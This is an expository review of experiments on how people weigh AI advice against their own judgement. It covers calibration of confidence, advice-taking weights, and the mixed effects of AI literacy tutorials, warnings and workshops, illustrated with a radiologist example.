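Most of what a person knows about a case may also be available to the AI. In a 2023 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. Overlap is hard to avoid when both judgements come from the same image. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this overlap mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has.

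### Reading a confidence figure

Some people take a warning sign as reassurance. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults tell similar animals apart and judge which of two photographs showed more people. Some questions came with an AI recommendation, sometimes with short videos about the system's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of question, and its output for the question at hand (for the animals, the probability it assigned to each). Participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the recommendation, so the study shows whether they accepted or rejected advice, but not how they handled disagreement with it.

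For some of the wrong animal recommendations, the system had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities, which should have been a reason for doubt. Participants with strong maths rejected these recommendations more often if they had watched the video with the probabilities, but participants with weaker maths rejected them less often. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, so the contrast is tentative. Still, it suggests that some people need to learn how to read a confidence figure before seeing one helps them.

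Participants who watched the accuracy videos did not follow the more accurate systems more often, even though stated accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. All four kinds of video were associated with more acceptance of advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a later fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o in mid-2024 and found that participants responded too little to the AI's confident predictions. The researchers attribute this more to people overrating their own information than to a lack of confidence in the AI. If that is right, teaching people what the AI's confidence figure means would correct only the smaller part of the problem.

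### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

Suresh and colleagues also tested their participants' knowledge of maths, logic and machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. Overall, participants accepted about 90% of right recommendations and 71% of wrong ones. When the recommendation was wrong, the 19 people who scored high on both maths and machine learning answered correctly more often than three of the four other groups, but they still followed many wrong recommendations.

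Their knowledge of machine learning may not have been the reason. Among participants with similar maths scores, those with medium knowledge of machine learning did no better on wrong recommendations than those with little. But among participants with medium knowledge, those with stronger maths did significantly better on questions where they had to watch all the videos. Participants also judged their own expertise poorly, as more people called themselves experts in the low-scoring group than in either higher-scoring group. Asking people in a survey how much they know about AI may therefore measure confidence as much as knowledge.

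In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them reconsider. This allowed the researchers to observe how people responded when the advice disagreed with them. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background. The researchers compare this to other subjects, where beginners soon feel they understand more than they do.

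If background causes this pattern, a short course could take complete novices from rejecting too much advice to accepting too much. But Horowitz and Kahn's measure of "background" combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, and a course that teaches facts can't supply years of experience.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets, who were tested in May 2025, were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. All cadets receive some instruction in AI and in high-stakes decisions. The researchers think this probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

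Several other explanations are possible. The academy selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in combat. The 236 cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and earned a small course bonus for taking part. The public sample came from the earlier nine-country survey, published at the end of June 2023, so the cadets had at least 22 more months to get used to AI.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports across seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were usually more open to using AI. They were more likely to find it magical, although they rated it as less capable and less ethical than more literate people did. The relationship reversed for tasks that do not seem to require human qualities such as humour or emotion, so it may not hold for a system that reads scans. The studies measured willingness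 to use AI, past use and preferences, not responses to disagreement, and someone keen to use AI might still be good at spotting its errors.

None of these correlations shows that teaching AI literacy would improve decisions, because people who have it differ from others in ways that also affect how they handle advice. Suppose people with strong maths reject half of all wrong advice, people with weak maths reject a fifth, and a course on AI changes neither figure. If 80 of 100 people with strong maths and 20 of 100 with weak maths have taken the course, those who took it will reject 44% of wrong advice and those who didn't will reject 26%, only because more of those who took it have strong maths.

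Knowledge of AI can also accompany good decisions without causing them. Someone who has caught an AI system in a serious mistake may then check its answers more carefully and also read up on how such systems work. If a hospital sends all its staff on a course, many of them will have had no such experience and would never have chosen to study AI. Randomly assigning staff to take the course or not would show how it affects their decisions.

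## What must people know about their own judgement?

A radiologist could know exactly how accurate a system is and still not know whether to follow it when they disagree, because the odds that it is right also depend on her own accuracy. If the system is right on 85% of scans and its errors are independent of hers, the odds change with her accuracy as follows.

| Radiologist's accuracy alone | Odds that the system is right when they disagree |
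|---|---|
| 50% | 5.67 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.43 to 1 |
| 85% | 1 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.30 to 1 |

If she is right on 70% of scans but believes she is right on 90%, she will put the odds that the AI is right at 0.63 to 1. She will then keep her first view in every disagreement, although she would do better to defer to the AI each time. The game-show participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment also overrated their first guesses.

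### The weight people give to advice

People favoured their own opinions over other people's advice long before they had AI systems to disagree with. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. Researchers usually study it with numerical answers, because a number lets them measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight given to advice = (final answer − first view) / (advice − first view)

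If the radiologist measures a spot at 10 mm, a colleague measures it at 16 mm, and she then reports 12 mm, she has moved 2 mm out of a possible 6 and given the advice a weight of one third. A weight of 0 means she ignored her colleague, and 1 means she adopted the colleague's figure. The calculation needs a recorded first view, so it applies only to observed disagreements.

One third is also about the weight people typically give to advice, according to 2006 work by Bonaccio and Dalal cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. Suppose that the radiologist's measurements have a typical error of 3 mm, that neither she nor her adviser tends to measure too high or too low, and that their errors are independent.

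| Weight given to advice | Typical error, equally accurate adviser | Typical error, adviser with half her error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 mm | 3.0 mm |
| One third | 2.2 mm | 2.1 mm |
| One half | 2.1 mm | 1.7 mm |
| Four fifths | 2.5 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 1 | 3.0 mm | 1.5 mm |

With an equally accurate adviser, she does best by taking the average, and giving the advice a weight of one third adds almost nothing to her error. With the better adviser, the best weight is four fifths, and a weight of one third makes her error more than 50% larger than it need be. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* similarly notes that in experiments with expert advisers, even someone who splits the difference is discounting the advice. The right-hand column applies to AI systems that outperform their users.

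An average weight of one third can also result from a worse habit. *Seeking advice* reports that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. If the radiologist averaged in two thirds of cases and ignored her colleague in the rest, her mean weight would still be one third, but her typical error with the equally accurate colleague would be 2.4 mm. People lose more accuracy when there are several advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give others' opinions roughly the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight, although eight contain far more information than two.

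People may favour their own view because they have access to their own thoughts but not to the adviser's, which is one explanation that Yaniv discusses. The radiologist remembers what she saw in the left lung and why she dismissed it, but the system gives her only a mark on the image. Her own answer therefore seems better supported, whether or not it is.

A second explanation is that the habit is reasonable. Participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that trusting too easily can be very harmful outside the experiment. An adviser may be careless or want to sell something. This is a good reason to be cautious with a stranger's advice, but a much weaker one when a hospital has measured a system's accuracy on its own patients, because the measurement already accounts for the risk of bad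 advice.

### Overall accuracy and confidence in a single case

In a yes-or-no decision, the radiologist cannot move a third of the way toward the system's answer, so she has to use her self-assessment to decide whether to keep her own answer or change it. She can know how accurate she is overall and still not know which of her answers are less reliable. Suppose she feels sure on half the scans and is right on 90% of them, and feels unsure on the other half and is right on 50%. The system is right on 85% of each half.

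| What she believes about herself | What she does in disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| She is right on 90% of all scans | Keeps every first view | 70% |
| She is right on 70% of all scans | Always gives way | 85% |
| She is right on 90% when sure, 50% when unsure | Keeps her answer only when sure | 87.5% |

Correcting her overall estimate changes her threshold for accepting advice and raises her score by 15 points. Learning how reliable her feeling of sureness is improves her discrimination and adds another 2.5 points, and she outperforms the system only with this second gain.

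Feedback on accuracy could teach someone who reads medical scans how often she is right overall, or how well her confidence matches her accuracy. An instructor who tells her that she got 70 of 100 scans right teaches her the first. To teach her the second, the instructor must ask how sure she is before each answer and then show her how often she was right at each level of confidence.

### A tutorial on misjudged competence

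*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested the first kind of lesson. It starts from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it, partly because they lack the skill to notice their own errors. The researchers expected such people to dismiss good advice from an AI system, and hoped that a tutorial showing them their mistakes would stop them from doing so.

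The 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. For each question they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer, so their disagreements with it were directly observable. They answered six questions, then four more, then another six, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

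The four questions in the middle formed the tutorial. A randomly chosen half of the participants learned the correct answer to each one, and whenever they had got it wrong they also read an explanation of why the correct answer was right and why theirs was not. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. The AI was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial exposed its failings along with theirs. (Some participants in both halves also saw which phrases had influenced the AI, which made no detectable difference.)

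On the first set of questions, those who overestimated their scores did worst and changed their answers least.

| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer in disagreements | Ended up right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 28% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. The lower rate of switching supports this, but the gap in accuracy partly results from how they grouped people. They sorted participants by the difference between estimated and actual score, so anyone who scored badly was more likely to land in the bottom row, whatever they thought of their own ability. Participants also estimated their score on their final answers, which they gave after seeing the advice. Someone could therefore judge their own reasoning perfectly and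 still overestimate their score because they had taken bad advice.

After the tutorial, people who had misjudged their scores were off by an average of 1.14 questions out of six, down from 1.67. How their decisions changed depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated their scores. In the table, r is again the share of right corrections accepted, and s is the share of wrong corrections rejected.

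| | Underestimated at first (37 people) | Overestimated at first (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% to 55% | 46% to 51% |
| Ended up right in disagreements | 68% to 44% | 27% to 41% |
| r | 68% to 45% | 24% to 36% |
| s | 72% to 30% | 29% to 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer in disagreements | 47% to 48% | 31% to 36% |

The tutorial seems to have helped the overestimators, for whom it was meant, and badly harmed the underestimators. The underestimators' falls in accuracy, r and s were statistically significant. None of the overestimators' gains met the significance threshold, which was strict because the study tested several hypotheses, but the gain in disagreements came very close.

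He and colleagues offer two explanations for the harm. People who learned that they were better than they had thought may have come to feel superior to the AI, or they may have lost faith in it after seeing it make mistakes. Either change should have made them switch to the AI's answer less often, but they switched about as often as before (47% and then 48%), and in the wrong cases. They gave up more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, whereas someone who distrusted it would have given up fewer. Their stated trust in the AI doesn't help explain the harm either, because the tutorial left trust unchanged across the trained participants as a whole.

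Luck could produce the same pattern. If people all get three of six questions right on average and always estimate three, one may by chance get five right and count as an underestimator, while another gets one right and counts as an overestimator. On the next six questions each will get about three, so the first will appear to get worse and the second to get better, and both estimates will be closer to the truth, although neither person has learned anything. This is called regression to the mean. To rule it out, He and colleagues would have had to check whether under- and overestimators who had no tutorial changed by the same amount, but they made the before-and-after comparison only among people who had taken it.

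Comparing everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, on the last six questions, avoids this distortion by luck. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or in any measure of reliance. They suggest that the tutorial helped some participants and harmed others, and that these effects cancelled out. That is possible, but a tutorial with no effect would give the same result. The measures are also coarse, because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set, so each person's s is based on at most two cases.

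He and colleagues recommend tutorials that show people both their own strengths and weaknesses and the system's. Even if the harm they found was partly due to chance, the advice is sensible for the radiologist. A session that showed her only her mistakes would help if she overrates herself, but it would be useless or even harmful if she already defers to the system too easily.

### Calibrating confidence case by case

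He and colleagues corrected people's view of their performance on the whole task. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) object in *Are You Really Sure?* that handling a disagreement requires judging a single case, so they study people's confidence in individual answers.

In their first experiment, 94 online participants judged from short profiles whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. Ma and colleagues measured each person's calibration with the expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If the radiologist claims 90% confidence on half her scans and 70% on the other half,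 and is right on 70% of each, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and her calibration error is 10 points.

People with larger calibration errors showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). These correlations alone do not show that poor calibration causes either problem. People who are bad at the task may have both worse calibration and worse final answers, and the two reliance measures include cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

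A narrower analysis used only the disagreements of the 50 participants who also saw the AI's confidence. Their final answers were wrong more often when they had been confident in a wrong first answer or hesitant about a right one. We would expect this if people keep their answer when they are confident and switch when they are hesitant. Showing the AI's confidence raised under-reliance and lowered over-reliance but left accuracy about the same, so it seems to have made people less willing to switch without making them better at judging when to.

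The researchers then tried three ways of improving people's confidence judgements, in a second experiment without any AI:

- In "Think the Opposite", participants had to say which features of a profile pointed to the other answer, and why they might be wrong, before stating their confidence.
- In "Thinking in Bets", they could stake coins worth real money on each answer.
- In "Calibration Status Feedback", they learned after each answer whether it was right and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. Later they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

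Thinking of the opposite and feedback both brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not clearly do so. Participants found thinking of the opposite more demanding and liked it less. It is also a prompt given with every decision. Feedback is closer to training, because people can apply what they learn from it to cases they see after it stops.

A third experiment reintroduced the AI and displayed its confidence so that participants could compare it with their own. Participants whose confidence the researchers had calibrated performed better than an uncalibrated group and showed less under-reliance, but not less over-reliance. This result is more encouraging than the tutorial's because the experiment compared people who had help with people who did not. If over-reliance stayed the same, the calibrated participants had become better at telling right advice from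 wrong, but if it rose slightly, they may only have become more willing to accept advice that was usually right.

People can also be well calibrated without knowing which of their answers are more likely to be right. If the radiologist had claimed 70% confidence on every scan and been right on 70% of them, her calibration error would be zero, but she couldn't use her confidence to decide which answers to keep. She would have to defer every time she disagreed with a system that was right 85% of the time. Feedback that only lowers inflated confidence to the right average can correct her threshold for deferring, but to improve on the system's answers, she must also be able to tell her strong answers from her weak ones.

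### Self-assessment with language models

In the experiments by He and Ma, people answered a question themselves before a system gave them one fixed answer. Users of large language models often ask before they have an answer of their own. A further problem, found in studies of these users, is that the model's answer can change how they judge their own ability.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with an AI's help. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population had without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 participants gave similar results. Aalto University, which led the work, reports in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*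 that the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, and that most participants asked ChatGPT only once per question.

Strong and weak performers alike misjudged their results, so the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This casts doubt on the idea that AI literacy will correct self-assessment, although it is again only a correlation.

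*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers an explanation. People's unaided work is a fairly good guide to their competence, but with AI a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence lies in the system. A radiologist who drafts her reports with an AI system may take their quality as evidence of her own skill. To find out how good her own judgement is, she needs feedback on answers she gave before seeing the system's, because a score for their joint work doesn't measure her judgement separately.

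Fernandes and colleagues measured this kind of joint score and did not record what participants would have answered alone. Their study therefore shows that people misjudge how well they do with AI, but the researchers did not observe disagreement.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people how confident they were before and after seeing AI advice. In the first of two experiments, run in February and March 2024, 200 participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. They could look at advice that GPT-4 had written in advance, and did so for 81% of the events. People who were confident in their own planning asked for advice less often and used less of it. People who were confident in the AI asked more often and used more. So people do weigh their confidence in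 themselves against their confidence in the AI before they see any advice.

Participants who asked the AI for advice were worse at noticing what the advice lacked. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each plan the AI offered. Participants who asked for advice included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who planned alone. Plans made with advice were otherwise much more complete, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made alone. Over half of the plans made with advice were near copies of the AI's text. Since participants chose whether to ask, those who declined may have known more about planning.

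In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 participants would receive advice. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. Participants did not write their own plan first, so the researchers did not observe disagreement in either experiment. Together, the experiments suggest that a person's confidence after reading the advice is a poor measure of how likely their first view was to be right, because the advice has already affected that confidence.

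### Losing "I don't know"

People who assess their own knowledge honestly will sometimes conclude that they have no idea. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five experiments on whether access to AI changes people's willingness to admit this. The 3,132 participants saw six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. More advanced models often answered most of them correctly.

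In one of the experiments, with 310 participants, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. The other experiments found a similarly steep drop from lower starting rates, and the rate also fell when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it (from 35% to 1%).

| When nothing was at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, out of 100 (one experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |
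| Correct answers (pooled across experiments) | 27.5% | 9.2% |

The fall in correct answers suggests that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some participants must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. The researchers infer this from the difference between the groups. They didn't record participants' initial views, so we can't tell who disagreed with the AI.

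Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was bad, but the participants didn't know it was bad. Someone who thinks an AI system is usually right has a reason to answer once it has supplied an answer, and in these conditions there was no penalty for a wrong one. When the researchers added a ten-cent reward for each right answer and a ten-cent penalty for each wrong one, it paid to answer whenever one was more than 50% sure. Average confidence with AI was then 73.5, so answering was consistent with what people believed, although the belief was mistaken. Without AI, average confidence was only 37.7, yet people still answered 79% of the questions, which suggests that they were too willing to guess even without the AI making them surer.

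In the three experiments that tested payment for accuracy, people with AI gave right answers more often when they were paid, and they consulted the AI less where they had a choice. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes at every question, the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without AI. Incentives can evidently make people more careful, but these restored only a little of their willingness to say "I don't know". The researchers list as an open question whether that willingness would fall as far with a system that is usually right.

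These participants deferred heavily to the AI, whereas people in advice experiments typically move only a third of the way towards an adviser. The two findings are compatible because people in advice experiments commit to an answer first and then defend it, as they also did with AI advice in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. On the film questions, many people had no initial view to defend, and they saw the AI's answer before committing to one. The radiologist may likewise be too stubborn about a spot she has already examined and too trusting about one that the system marks before she has looked.

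## Does teaching people how AI works in general help?

A general lesson about AI is easy to provide because one text or workshop can serve people who use many different systems. But if the reasoning about the radiologist is right, such a lesson should change how readily people accept advice more than how well they tell good advice from bad. Experiments with students and lay users only partly test this prediction, because few of them recorded what people thought before they saw the advice.

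### A short text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment from October 2024 with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each student read one of two texts, chosen at random. The 17 students in the control group read only an introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, while the other students read the same introduction followed by additional text.

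The other 19 students read on about how ChatGPT produces text by predicting the next word, how to write a clear prompt, and where ChatGPT tends to fail, with screenshots of some of its mistakes. The longer text also explained that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and recommended asking a question several times, asking for the reasoning, and checking facts elsewhere. These students read for 4.3 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the control group.

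All the students then worked through eight maths puzzles meant for grades 7 and 8. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The students first decided whether to use that answer. If they declined, they had to choose from four other answers and could not go back to GPT-4o's. They saw each puzzle and the advice together, without first giving their own answer, so the experiment measured whether they accepted or rejected the advice, not how they responded when it disagreed with them.

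| | Control text | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| d′ (rough calculation) | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was. The bottom row shows discrimination (d′), calculated from the group averages with the earlier formula. If the text had only made students more sceptical, d′ would have stayed at 0.73, and we would expect over-reliance to fall to about 35% as under-reliance rose to 37%. Over-reliance fell only to 49%, which suggests that the trained students became warier and also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

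That calculation is only a rough guide. It includes cases in which the student would have reached ChatGPT's answer alone, so it partly measures skill at the puzzles. The gap in d′ could also be due to chance, because there were only 36 students and each saw four right and four wrong answers. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that the text failed to reduce over-reliance. The averages and their spread are compatible with the text having changed over-reliance by anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall the size of the one observed, Puppart and Aru would have needed about 250 students in each group.

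The researchers also excluded five students who read the training text in under 30 seconds. This removed the most careless readers from the trained group but not from the control group. If careless readers also tend to accept whatever answer they see, excluding them exaggerated how much the text increased scepticism.

### Why the warning may not have helped

The training text included an accurate warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes in maths and logic. But all eight puzzles in the test involved maths or logic, so the warning gave students as much reason to doubt ChatGPT's four correct answers as its four wrong ones. To tell them apart, students had to check the reasoning in each screenshot.

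Some of the errors were easy to find that way. In a puzzle about four girls aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, ChatGPT's solution gave one of them an age of 6. In another, about the weights of five objects, its solution gave one object a weight of −200 grams. More than half of the 36 students accepted each of these answers. The training text had recommended looking for flaws in ChatGPT's reasoning, but the trained students may not have done so, since they spent no longer on their decisions than the others.

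Puppart and Aru point out that students who took longer to decide were less likely to accept wrong answers, but these students were also more likely to reject right ones. Slower decisions in this experiment may therefore reflect hesitation as much as careful checking.

Students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT often still got the puzzle wrong. They chose the right answer in only 22 of these 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Rejecting a right answer guaranteed a mistake, because students were not allowed to return to ChatGPT's answer. Across both groups, students got 43% of the puzzles right, while accepting every ChatGPT answer would have given 50%. The rule against returning to ChatGPT's answer makes scepticism look more harmful than it would be in ordinary use, where a student can work through a problem, reach the same answer as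 the AI and keep it.

Puppart and Aru consider whether the text failed to teach anything. Trained students said they had learned more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which they may already have known. Puppart and Aru also doubt that the text made students generally averse to ChatGPT, since aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance fell by seven points, and the experiment was too small to show whether that fall was real, so some aversion remains a plausible part of the explanation.

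### Earlier texts with better results

Researchers were testing such lessons before ChatGPT existed. According to Puppart and Aru, a short text that Chiang and Yin studied in 2021, cautioning that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data, significantly reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin then studied broader lessons for lay people in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022). Puppart and Aru also report that a five-minute AI literacy text, which Morrill and Noetel tested with university students in 2023, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

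Chiang and Yin may have got a better result than Puppart and Aru because of what the text said. Only some cases involve unfamiliar data, so a person who can recognise it has a reason to doubt the advice in those cases and keep accepting it in others, much as the radiologist could use surgical scars to decide which markings to doubt. The warning given to students in the Estonian experiment applied to every puzzle, so it gave them no reason to doubt the advice on one puzzle more than on another.

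Morrill and Noetel's result is harder to reconcile with the Estonian one, because both texts were general and took about the same time to read. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Students in 2024 had probably already used ChatGPT, and a few minutes of reading may not change a habit built over many conversations. The difference between the results could also be due to chance, because the Estonian sample was small.

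### Telling people to be sceptical

Chatbots often display a reminder that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether a similar warning helps when people receive it before they start work. They ran four experiments with 131 participants in total. Some participants sorted coloured shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task had a laboratory version and an online version.

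Participants first sorted 216 images without advice. In a later session, they sorted the same material again with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had constructed the advice themselves, making it right about 90% of the time at the start and end, and steadily worse in between, down to 45%. They could identify when a participant disagreed with the advice by comparing it with that participant's earlier answer.

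Everyone learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. A randomly chosen half also learned that people can often spot these errors and that their intuition is a useful guide. They were told to use the advice but stay cautious, and to decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The sceptical instruction did not change how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their earlier one. The data were roughly 30 times more likely if the instruction had no effect on switching than if it had one. Peters and Scharlau also calculated a d′ for the task itself, rather than for the advice, to measure how well participants told the two kinds of image apart. Advice improved this d′ by 0.89 with the neutral instruction and by 0.85 with the sceptical one.

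Participants given the sceptical instruction gained less from right advice (1.4 compared with 1.5), a credible difference by the researchers' statistical standard. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice (0.64 compared with 0.68), but that difference was not credible. We would expect this pattern if the instruction made people slightly stricter about accepting advice. About 80% of the advice was right, so being stricter would tend to lose people more right answers than it saved.

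Participants noticed when the advice got worse. They reported less trust and more distrust, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Yet they performed about as well after the period of bad advice as before it. People can evidently become more suspicious of a system without using its advice any differently.

The warning in these experiments was mild and came with praise for the AI. A stronger warning might have had more effect, though not necessarily a good one. Participants had also given their first views at least a day earlier, so some may have changed an answer for reasons other than the advice. Peters and Scharlau cite mixed results from 2024 on chatbot disclaimers. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer before the conversation did not change users' attitudes to the chatbot's output, while Bo and colleagues found that users over-relied on the chatbot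 less when the disclaimer stayed on screen throughout.

### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer lesson in a French middle school, with pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. Of the 116 pupils in the analysis, 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent writing can still be inaccurate.

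The pupils also practised in small groups. They received a goal and a prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They then tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary. None of the exercises used the science problems from the later test.

Two days later, each pupil solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and three left out something important, so the answer was likely to be vague or incomplete. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked further questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

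| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| d′ for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The differences in accepting incomplete prompts, in follow-up questions and in final scores were statistically significant, but the differences in accepting complete prompts and in d′ were not. So there is no firm evidence that the workshop made pupils better at recognising a bad prompt. Clerc and colleagues suggest that it may instead have helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it, by rewriting the prompt or asking another question.

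Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers. Both groups were more likely to judge an answer correct when the prompt had been complete, and the difference was larger in the workshop group. But the researchers did not keep the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they used the type of prompt to indicate how good the answer was likely to be. They had checked separately that incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers. A pupil who got a good answer from an incomplete prompt, and recognised that it was good, would therefore have counted against her group.

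Pupils in the control group, who did not take the workshop, scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete suggested prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils who did the same scored 1.6 points higher, but they chose which problems to intervene on, so that figure isn't a clean test of cause. Like the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers and then usually chose another wrong one, pupils in the control group often had nothing better to replace the prompt with.

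### How far the workshop result can be trusted

The gain in final scores was small. A randomly chosen pupil from the workshop group would outscore one from the other group about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. Clerc and colleagues compared the groups with a rank-based test, which gave a p-value of 0.040. A rough calculation from the two averages puts the true difference between a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of 2.4.

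The researchers also had to assign whole classes according to the school timetable, so they could not randomise pupils individually. If one class had a better science teacher, all its pupils might do better for reasons unrelated to the workshop. The statistical analysis treated pupils as independent, and if classmates resemble each other, this makes the results look more certain than they are. The two groups had similar attitudes to AI beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of their ability in science.

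Absences may have distorted the comparison too. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 more did not finish all six problems. The control group attended only one session, so it could not lose anyone between sessions. If pupils who are often absent tend to be weaker at science, losing them would have raised the workshop group's average.

The follow-up questions are the strongest result, because the difference was large (0.8 standard deviations) and is harder to explain by a moderate difference in science ability. But asking a follow-up question is not the same as handling a disagreement. Pupils rated their confidence before using the chatbot but did not write down an answer, so the study cannot show when the chatbot's answer differed from what they thought. "Acceptance" in this study also means accepting the suggested prompts, not the chatbot's answers, so acceptance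 rates do not measure over-reliance.

### Lessons that change whether people ask

Some lessons aim to influence people before they receive any advice. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues) reports a trial, registered in 2024, with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch an animation, look at a set of images, or see no educational material. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems.

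For higher-risk problems, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 among those who saw the images and 2.42 among those who watched the animation. For lower-risk problems, the lesson made no difference. This shows that a brief lesson can make people warier on higher-risk problems without making them warier in general.

However, the participants were distinguishing between high and low stakes, not between right and wrong answers. ChatGPT may answer a serious question correctly and a trivial one incorrectly. The trial also measured intentions, and people who intend not to ask ChatGPT may still ask it when they are worried at night and can't reach a doctor. If they stay away from it, they have no advice from it to disagree with, and whether they are better off depends on what they do instead.

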